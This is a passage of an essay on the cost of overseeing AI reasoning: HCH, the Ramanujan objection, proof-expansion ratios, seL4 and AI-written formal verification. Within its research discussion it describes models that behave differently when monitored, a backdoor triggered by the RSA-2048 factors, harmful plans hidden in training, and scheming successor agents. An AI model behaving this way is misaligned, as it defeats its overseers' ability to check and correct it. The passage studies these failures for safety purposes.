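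The overseer's beliefs are its answers to questions. A computation may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it rates a certain line of play as winning for Black. An interpretation is unreasonable if the hard part of the reasoning happens in the interpretation rather than in the computation. A program that prints "yes" to every question does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem just because it would print "yes" when asked whether the theorem is true.

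The overseer "dominates" the computation if we would always side with the overseer after hearing from both. For a quantity X, this implies

E[X | the overseer's estimate is a and the computation's is c] = a

where E stands for our own best estimate. Suppose the overseer gives a bridge design a 70% chance of lasting a century, and the computation's behaviour implies 20%. We would adopt 70%, because we expect the overseer to have already taken account of whatever lay behind the 20%. The definition depends on who "we" are, since an overseer that lacks some fact we know cannot dominate from our point of view. Christiano presents it as preliminary.

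No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because there is always a larger computation. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's budget grow with the size of the computation. His working assumption is that an overseer with budget kN can dominate any computation of size N, for some small constant k.

This k is similar to an expansion ratio, but it compares amounts of work instead of lengths of text, so it is defined even when the computation leaves no text. N can include the work of training. In Christiano's main examples, the computation searches for a program that fits known cases and then applies it to new ones, and the overseer can do k times as much work as the whole process takes. The assumption therefore allows the overseer more work than it first seems to, because a network that answers in a second may have taken months to train.

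A large constant factor could still make checking useless. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, discusses a proposal in which an overseer searches a computation for sabotage. Suppose a computation of a given size goes wrong with probability ε, and an overseer k times as large goes wrong with probability kε. A majority vote of three independent checks then fails with probability of about k²ε², ignoring a factor of three. If ε is one in a million, the vote fails one time in 10 billion when k is 10, but one time in a million when k is 1,000, which is no better than having no check.

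Christiano's reasons for hoping that k is small come from three imagined programs.

The first program derives its answers from hidden axioms by ordinary deduction. The overseer can repeat the deductions, see that they match the known cases, come to trust the axioms, and then follow the program's deductions to new conclusions. This takes little more work than running the program, and this case is the closest to a mathematical proof.

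The second simulates a room atom by atom, including the people in it. To learn what the simulation implies about Alice and Bob, the overseer has to find out which atoms make up each of them. Christiano hopes that finding this link between atoms and people is not much harder than finding the simulation, because a simulation that explains facts about people must already contain much of the link.

The third program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy certain consistency rules, it picks the one that maximizes a particular formula. Each row corresponds to some event in the world, but the program doesn't record which one. Christiano accepts that an argument for why this works could be much longer than the method and much harder to find. He doesn't expect every good method to have an understandable argument in its favour, and for those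 without one he relies on their record of past success. He says his discussion of how the overseer would interpret the rest of the table is speculative.

### The tree of people behind the claim

Christiano's usual candidate for a universal overseer is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". As Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021), one model of a good answer is what a person would say with more thought and more resources. HCH makes this precise by supposing that the person can ask copies of themselves sub-questions, that those copies can ask further copies, and so on.

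Suppose the question is whether a medical study is sound. The person at the top might ask one copy whether the patients were assigned at random, another whether too many dropped out, and a third whether the statistics fit the data. If everyone above the bottom level asks three questions and the tree has four levels below the top, 121 copies take part. Each reads only its own question and the answers to any sub-questions it asks. The budget is the total amount of work in the tree.

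Nobody can build HCH, since it needs an enormous number of exact copies of a person. It serves as an ideal for training methods in which a person judges the next AI system with help from several copies of the current one. One participant in online discussions of HCH guessed that ten levels, with ten sub-questions per person and a day for each, would be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, which comes to more than a billion days of work. Another participant doubted this, because a day isn't long enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

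The doubt applies to more than calculus. People in the tree can pass on anything they can put into words, but a skill that takes years of practice has to still work when it is divided into questions and answers.

### The Ramanujan objection

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to argue this point. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them, but he often seemed unable to explain where they came from. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the puzzle asks for n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for every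 possible length of street. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

The answer is easy to check, since with n = 288 and x = 204 the numbers on each side of x add up to 20,706. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning can verify results like Ramanujan's, but he doubts whether any amount of it could reproduce the intuition that led to them. HCH would have to reproduce that intuition to match an AI theorem-prover that relied on the same kind of intuition.

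For this puzzle it can. Setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, and a little algebra turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

The fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must therefore be very close to √2. The best approximations to √2 come from its continued fraction, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and every second one (3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408) satisfies the equation. The fraction 577/408 gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so n = 288 and x = 204. An experienced number theorist could see the connection within a minute, and continued fractions were one of Ramanujan's favourite subjects. Bruce Berndt, who worked through all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan reasoned out every step.

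Ramanujan's work is weak evidence that some reasoning cannot be broken into steps. If Berndt is right, Ramanujan had derivations and just didn't write them down. A trained network is a stronger example, because its weights may have been formed by millions of small adjustments that never corresponded to steps in an argument.

The overseer's purpose also matters. To accept a theorem, an overseer needs a proof and can ignore how anyone thought of the statement. But when it is deciding whether to rely on an unproved conjecture, or on advice about a new medicine, the intuition behind the claim may be its only evidence.

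### If understanding costs more than kN

A commenter on Zhu's post questioned the constant k. To match an opaque theorem-prover, HCH would probably have to reverse-engineer it, work out why it succeeds and then reason in the same way, which might require new theory. For a prover like Ramanujan, HCH might need to develop a good account of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then discover that the prover uses a rough version of it. The commenter saw no reason why the cost should stay proportional to N, and thought it could easily be super-linear or even super-polynomial (eventually outgrowing every fixed power of N).

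The table shows how much depends on this. The three formulas are only illustrations.

| Overseer's budget | Computation of 1,000 steps | Computation of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10N | 10,000 | 10 million |
| N² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 2 to the power √N | about 3 billion | about 10³⁰¹ |

In the first row, the overseer does ten times the work at either size. In the second row, its overhead rises from a thousandfold to a millionfold, so overhead is largest for the systems that most need oversight. In the last row, overseeing the larger computation is impossible.

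No theorem or measurement settles which row is closest to the truth for trained networks. The speed-up theorems of logic show that some short arguments have no short replacement for a weaker checker, but they concern proofs, and a network's weights are not a proof in any system. Christiano's hope for a small k relies partly on idealized overseers that search perfectly. As Shah points out, such an overseer finds the best argument without using any of its budget, and then only has to present it. A real overseer has to use some of its budget on the search, although it may get hints from the network's weights and training data.

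### Relying on an intuition without taking it apart

An overseer may be able to use a method without understanding it. Christiano argues that in cases like the stock-market table, a universal reasoner can learn from experience that a method works. Suppose a method has answered 3,000 questions that people could check, all correctly. A method that got one in a thousand such questions wrong would have only about a 5% chance of answering all 3,000 correctly. This kind of justification is short, and its length does not depend on how complicated the method is.

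A method's track record covers only questions like the ones people checked. If all 3,000 checked answers were right, the method may give true answers in general, or only where someone can check. Both explanations predict the same 3,000 successes, so the record cannot favour one over the other. An overseer who starts at odds of nine to one for the first explanation is still at nine to one after a million successes. If an argument depends on 20 unrelated methods, each with the same 10% doubt, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

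One reply is that the second explanation is more complicated and should start with a much lower probability. Errors on unchecked questions are also usually not catastrophic unless something in the system chooses them to gain an advantage. But current models could plausibly treat checked and unchecked questions differently. 凤凰网科技 reports that models in the institute's tests sometimes changed their performance depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

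The overseer could instead try to understand only the facts that might make a method untrustworthy. This can save a lot of work with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line is much easier than working out a good line by hand, and the result probably contains no information that its user lacks, so the overseer has nothing hidden to look for. The Alignment Newsletter gives another example, in which a system that writes fiction copies a passage from an obscure book. The overseer doesn't have to understand how the system writes well, but it does have to find out about the copying. It could miss this unless it can search all the books or use what the system has stored about the source.

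A dangerous feature may leave nothing to find. Shah describes a system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. It would behave perfectly throughout training, when one could hardly say that it "knows" it will misbehave later. Evan Hubinger, summarized in the same issue, raises a related problem. The search for a harmful plan might take place during training and leave behind only a table of responses, which no reasonable interpretation would say contains a plan. The overseer would then have to examine the entire training process as well as the finished system, which increases N and therefore the budget.

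The strictest policy is to reject any computation the overseer can't understand within kN steps. The overseer then doesn't have to assume that kN steps are always enough. When they aren't, it gives no answer instead of a wrong one, as happens in a prover–estimator debate when the honest side has only an unstable argument.

Rejecting every conclusion that lacks a written derivation throws away useful ones, possibly including the best. Mathematicians who insisted on proofs had to wait decades for some of Ramanujan's results. A company that follows this rule may also lose out to one that uses the unexplained advice, if the advice is good. Rejecting an answer can also be riskier than accepting it. If a model predicts without explanation that a dam is about to fail, ignoring the prediction could be the overseer's most dangerous option.

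These policies can be combined, for example by accepting a track record for low-stakes questions and requiring an explanation for the rest. They replace the missing derivation with test results, a search for hidden dangers, or a refusal, so none of them gives an expansion ratio for the intuition.

### People judging one piece at a time

HCH assumes that people can do useful work on small pieces of a problem without seeing the whole. Researchers could test this by writing short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then having each participant judge one step without seeing the review or the other steps. This would show whether the participants' combined judgements distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

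False alarms would add up over the steps, as they do for a single checker. If people wrongly rejected a hypothetical 20% of valid steps, they would accept a valid five-step argument only about 33% of the time. If nine people decided each step by majority vote and their mistakes were independent, they would accept it about 91% of the time. That takes 45 judgements instead of five, so a reliable overseer made of ordinary people may need a k several times larger than the number of steps suggests.

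Voting fails when the mistakes have a common cause. If the meaning of a step depends on a sentence elsewhere in the review, all nine people lack that sentence and may make the same mistake. Including it with the step solves the problem, but someone has to know which sentence matters, and adding context to every step brings back the reading that dividing the review was meant to avoid.

Even a good result would show only that people can judge arguments someone has already written. Reproducing an unwritten intuition is harder, because nobody has divided it into steps.

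### Which arguments outside mathematics resemble proofs

The measured ratios should carry over best to arguments whose steps an expert could write out and a checker could judge one at a time from limited stated context. These arguments don't have to be about numbers. People successfully divide some practical work, as on production lines and in markets for interchangeable goods, but one part that can't be divided can delay everything that depends on it.

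| Argument | Part that resembles a proof | Part that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets its written specification | all of it | none, once the specification is fixed |
| A tax return follows the rules | applying rules to recorded amounts | deciding how to classify unusual income |
| A supplier broke a contract | matching dates and deliveries to clauses | deciding what counts as "reasonable effort" |
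| A medical study is unreliable | checking the calculations and the stated procedure | deciding how much a flaw matters |
| A scan shows a tumour | comparing measurements with written criteria | recognizing the shape |
| A new product will sell | arithmetic from stated assumptions | judging what people will like |

For the first row, people already use proof assistants, so the measurements apply almost directly. For the routine parts of the next three, an expansion factor of about 4 to 50 is a reasonable first guess, but only a guess, because it comes from mathematical texts. Legal arguments also leave out background. A lawyer may cite in one line a precedent that takes a newcomer days to understand, and only some later cases will use the same precedent.

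Most practical arguments combine steps that have a written derivation with steps that don't. Suppose a model recommends a biopsy in ten steps. The first is that a shadow on a scan looks like a tumour, and the other nine apply written guidelines to the patient's age, medicines and test results. If each of those nine is rewritten as ten smaller steps, the argument grows to 91 steps, but the first is unchanged. Quoting an overall expansion ratio of 9.1 would be misleading, because the recommendation depends on that first step. The model's results on several thousand scans with known diagnoses can support it, provided this patient's scan resembles them.

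## Whether the overhead makes explicit oversight impractical

Even when someone can write out every step of an argument, checking it may take more effort than the conclusion is worth. The effort depends on who writes the longer version, who checks it, and how much of it they check.

### A cost model

As before, N is the length of the original argument, now in tokens, r is the expansion ratio and F is the missing background. If n arguments share that background, each accounts for L tokens of text, where

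L = rN + F/n

If writing a token costs w, checking one costs c, and the verifier checks a fraction f of the text, then

cost per argument = L(w + fc)

A ten-page argument with 50 lines to a page and ten tokens to a line has N = 5,000 tokens. If r = 10 and 100 arguments share 5 million tokens of background, then L = 50,000 + 50,000 = 100,000 tokens, or 200 pages.

The prices per thousand tokens are rough assumptions:

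- $3 to write a formal proof, which is close to the list price for the second half of the Isabelle translation of Munkres, including failed attempts and rereading
- $0.025 to write ordinary prose
- $0.001 for a kernel to check a formal proof
- $20 for a person to check prose, at $60 an hour and ten minutes a page

| Case | Writing | Checking | Total at r = 10 | Total at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
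| A kernel checks a whole formal proof | $300 | $0.10 | $300 | $900 |
| A person reads a whole prose version | $2.50 | $2,000 | $2,003 | $6,008 |
| A person reads ten random pages of the prose version | $2.50 | $100 | $103 | $108 |

Almost all the money goes into writing the argument if a kernel checks it, and into checking if a person reads all of it. If the reader samples only ten pages, the length hardly matters, because they read the same amount whether there are 200 pages or 600. But a sample of ten pages out of 200 misses a single wrong step 95% of the time, so sampling suits only arguments that still hold with a few errors.

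If no other argument shares the background (n = 1), the text grows to 5.05 million tokens. The kernel case then costs about $15,000, and paying the person to read 10,100 pages costs about $101,000.

Time limits human readers before money does. At 50 lines a page, a formal proof of 200,000 lines fills 4,000 pages. Reading it at ten minutes a page takes 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. The original 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The Lean version's 13 million lines would fill 260,000 pages and take one person more than 20 years to read at ten minutes a page.

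Ten minutes a page is also optimistic for formal text. Xu, Li and colleagues point out in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) that a proof script usually doesn't show what remains to be proved at a given point. The proof assistant has to compute that, so someone with only a printout often wouldn't know what a line is for.

### A chain of overseers

A very capable AI system might explain its argument to a slightly weaker one, which explains it to a weaker one still, until the argument reaches a person. If the chain has five overseers and each needs a text four times as long as the one before, the last receives a text 4⁵ = 1,024 times as long as the original, so a ten-page argument grows to 10,240 pages.

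This applies when each overseer passes on the whole argument and the next one needs all of it expanded. Landau's book is close to a real example with two links. It grew when it was translated into Automath, and the translation would have grown again, by far more, if its writer had spelled out every small step.

The total is much smaller if each overseer can follow most of the text as it stands. If a fifth of the text needs a fourfold expansion at each link, it grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 per link, or about 10 over five links. If the first rewriting is a formal proof, a kernel can check it and nobody has to expand it further. In a debate where each round halves the disputed text, making the text 1,024 times longer adds ten rounds for the verifier, although the debaters do 1,024 times the work.

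Overseers could also pass on verdicts instead of arguments. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which one AI agent helps to show that its successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). That successor then helps to assess the next agent, and so on. If five ten-page arguments are each expanded fourfold for one overseer, they take 200 pages in total. But a mistake early in the chain could undermine everything after it. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 77% of the time.

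### The de Bruijn threshold

Wiedijk thought people would start using proof checkers for serious work once the de Bruijn factor fell below a certain value, which he called the de Bruijn threshold. This threshold would probably differ between kinds of mathematics. Since a formal text can hardly be as short as its informal version, he hoped the threshold would not be less than one.

The cost model gives a way to calculate such a threshold. If a checked argument is worth V and the background already exists, checking pays off when

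r < V / (N(w + fc))

Suppose V is $1,000 and N is again 5,000 tokens. Wiedijk estimated that a standard library would take two and a half years of work per megabyte. At $200,000 a year and four bytes per token, that comes to $2 per token written by hand.

| Who writes and who checks | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| A person writes a formal proof and a kernel checks it | 0.1 |
| An AI system writes prose and a person reads all of it | 10 |
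| An AI system writes a formal proof and a kernel checks it | 67 |

When people had to write the proofs, even a formal text as short as the original would have cost ten times what it was worth. For a result worth $100,000, however, the threshold was 10, meaning that a handwritten formal proof could be ten times as long as the original before it cost more than it was worth. This may explain why people formalized only a few famous theorems. Wiedijk expected better proof checkers to bring the expansion factor down to the threshold. Instead, the threshold has risen above the factor since 2025, because AI-written proofs are much cheaper to produce than those by people, even though they are often longer.

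### The 1979 case against verifying programs

Computer scientists had argued about the same overhead decades earlier, when they debated whether to prove programs correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns a few hours later to find a 20,000-line proof, about 67 times as long.

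They objected less to the length of proofs about programs than to the prospect that nobody would ever read one. They called these proofs "long and involved but shallow". In their view, a mathematical proof becomes credible because people read it, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the theorem elsewhere. An unread proof would have to be taken on blind faith, and they considered it worthless however much was at stake.

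They gave several other reasons for doubt:

- Formal proofs of some simple statements are impossibly long, so they thought that full automation was out of the question.
- Real programs change all the time, and they saw no reason why proving a modified program correct should be easier than starting again.
- The requirements for a program are informal, so nobody can formally prove that the specification captures them.
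- Specifications can be huge. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

In a letter to the editor, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited them with excellent observations but thought some of their conclusions were wrong. He also objected that they had compared sensible engineering without verification to a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

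"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that some proofs are impossibly long, but this point concerns statements that logicians chose for their difficulty and has little bearing on ordinary programs. The paper's other objections to program verification were harder to answer in 1979, because nobody had yet verified a working system of any size.

### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel is the small core of an operating system and has full access to the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof in Isabelle that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof shows, among other things, that the kernel can never crash or enter an infinite loop. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code are correct.

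The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. That ratio is only a third of the one De Millo and colleagues imagined, but the proof is ten times as long as the one in their story. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. About nine of the 20 went into reusable tools and libraries (F in the cost model), and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years.

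At $200,000 each, the 20 person-years cost $4 million. Klein and colleagues compare this with a strict security certification, which they say usually costs $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. The proof was cheaper by either figure, and the group says that certification would have given less assurance. The work on the C code also found 144 bugs, after testing and student projects had found 16.

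As De Millo and colleagues predicted, the proof is far too long for people to read as they would a mathematical proof. They were wrong that this would make it worthless, because Isabelle checks every step. A person still has to judge whether the abstract specification describes the right behaviour, but its 4,900 lines fill 98 pages, compared with 4,000 for the proof. Klein and colleagues accept that the proof cannot show whether users want the specified behaviour.

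The objection about change turned out to be partly right.

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Work to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimizations | small | low, roughly proportional to the change |
| A system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | altered 12% of the prototype's code and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
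| A new, single-use kind of access right | less than 5% of the code | about one person-year, 17% of the original effort |

The last change was small but took a disproportionate amount of work because it broke assumptions throughout the proof. Still, the team never had to start again, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported keeping the proof up to date for almost a decade as the kernel evolved. By 2015, Trustworthy Systems counted about 500,000 lines in all the proof files related to seL4.

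### Software proofs written by AI

Verifying one kernel of 8,700 lines did not show that verification was practical for ordinary software, and for years few projects could afford it. AI systems have since made proofs much cheaper to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At 50 lines a page, that is 3.6 million pages, which would take one person about 300 years to read.

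OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The guarantee is much narrower than seL4's and doesn't rule out wrong answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. They cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer.

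Other projects aim at stronger properties. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. Slides by Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey worked with Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The result has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas.

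AI-written proofs are not always much longer than human ones. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model wrote about 6,000 lines for a compiler proof, compared with about 4,200 in an earlier proof by human experts. The difference is far too small to cancel the savings in labour.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested how much proof writing people can leave to a model. They removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time, and had Claude write new ones. Claude proved all of them without expert help in about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma. People had already written the definitions and lemma statements, which is often the harder part of such a project.

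Their results also suggest that smaller steps need not take the writer more time. Claude took an average of 149 seconds for each of the 49 lemmas in three Iris files in Rocq. The corresponding Lean files divide the material into 72 smaller lemmas, which took an average of 97 seconds each. The total was about two hours in both cases, although the comparison involves two different proof assistants.

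The cost of a proof depends on which agent writes it as well as on its length. Xu and colleagues estimate that seL4 involves about 70,000 facts to prove, or 140,000 including those from earlier versions. They cite an average cost of $12.60 each for one existing agent, which would bring the total to between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. Their own agent solved 97.7% of the problems in a benchmark of facts about programs, at an average of $1.50 per solved problem. At that price, the total for seL4 would be $105,000 to $210,000, though its hardest invariants may cost much more than the average.

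When proofs are easy to produce, most of the effort goes into the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, how to model the system and what to assume. Their company sells this kind of work, so they have an interest in the claim, but it is consistent with experience from seL4 and from the AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026.

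### Formal methods and alignment research

Miranda proposes that a person check only the formal statement, and he expects this to work for most things people care about. He believes mathematics can in principle express even feelings, values and relationships, and says many oversight problems then come down to whether people are asking the right question.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, are much less hopeful about using oversight to check AI-written research on how to make AI safe, one of its most important uses. They say that some tasks in this research, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, but that others don't, and human judgement on those is systematically flawed. For example, if researchers train a small model to deceive people and then test whether they can detect the deception, someone has to decide how much the result reveals about a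 far more capable system.

An AI system could break the report of this experiment into small steps, but one step would still be that decision. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking it down helps if the remaining judgements are easier than the original one, and they consider it an open question how often they are.

They also describe an error that checking individual steps would not reveal. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of clearing a scheming agent. If their mistakes are independent, all ten clear it about one time in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all fail when it is wrong, the chance that all ten clear the agent is at least 10%. Assuming independence would then understate the risk by a factor of about a million, even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

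Longer studies do not help with this, and may hide the shared assumption among more text. Bowkis and colleagues propose, among other remedies, making the evidence shorter. An AI agent would replace a large body of research with a few new results that carry the same information, and a second agent would test those results by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He is optimistic about automating safety research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual research, for which the main test is whether people find it convincing after thinking about it. He proposes automating the first kind and using it to develop better ways of evaluating the second.

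Miranda's argument is strongest for claims that already have a precise statement, such as a theorem or a program's specification. He doesn't offer a formal definition of an honest or safe AI system, and without one a kernel can't check whether a system is honest or safe. Bowkis and colleagues therefore currently have the better case on whether a system is safe overall. Formal proofs can still settle parts of that question, such as whether the software meant to confine an AI system does so.

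### Which overheads each kind of oversight could bear

An overseer might check every action an AI system takes, check examples only during training, or check a few decisions with serious consequences. For each option, the table shows the largest expansion ratio that would fit an invented budget at the earlier prices. It assumes that the arguments need no new background and that checking prose with a small model costs as little as checking a formal proof with a kernel.

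| Use | Original argument | Budget | Small model checks prose | Kernel checks a formal proof | Person reads prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 tokens | $0.10 | 19 | below 1 | below 1 |
| A training example | 2,000 tokens | $200 | 3,800 | 33 | 5 |
| A high-stakes decision | 50,000 tokens | $1 million | 770,000 | 6,700 | 1,000 |

People cannot check every action even if the arguments get no longer. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs four minutes to read the reasons for each, the reading takes 667 hours a day, or 83 people working eight-hour days. If the arguments became ten times longer, it would take 833 people. Writing a new formal proof for each action is also too slow and too expensive. Kan and colleagues measured 321 seconds per lemma, so an agent that waited for one lemma before each action could take only about 270 actions a day.

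A small model could check short prose arguments at this speed, but its false alarms and missed errors limit the useful expansion to much less than the budget allows. The other option is to prove something once and apply it many times. Miranda mentions that Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. A program that enforces such rules can decide each request almost instantly. The proof takes a lot of work (a large F in the cost model), but that work is spread over millions of requests (a very large n). This works only for actions that a rule written in advance can identify, such as deleting a file, and not for actions that are harmful because of their purpose.

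More overhead is practical when oversight happens during training, because people pay for it only once. Checking 10,000 examples at $200 each costs $2 million, which is a fifth of a cent per answer if the model later gives a billion answers. A legibility tax, however, affects every answer, because the model remains less accurate after training. Oversight during training also provides weaker assurance, because nobody checks the later answers and the model may behave differently on questions unlike its training examples. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people cannot directly measure whether it does so on tasks they are unable to judge.

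For a rare decision with high stakes, even a thousandfold expansion may be practical. A 100-page argument would become 100,000 pages, which 20 people could read in about five months. If a kernel does the checking, the limit is several thousandfold. Decisions about releasing a more capable AI system could justify that much effort, but they also depend most on the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A developer might obtain a machine-checked proof, of almost any length, that the system cannot escape its test environment. The argument about whether its behaviour there predicts its behaviour elsewhere may take only a page, and more effort would not turn that page into steps that a weaker verifier can check.
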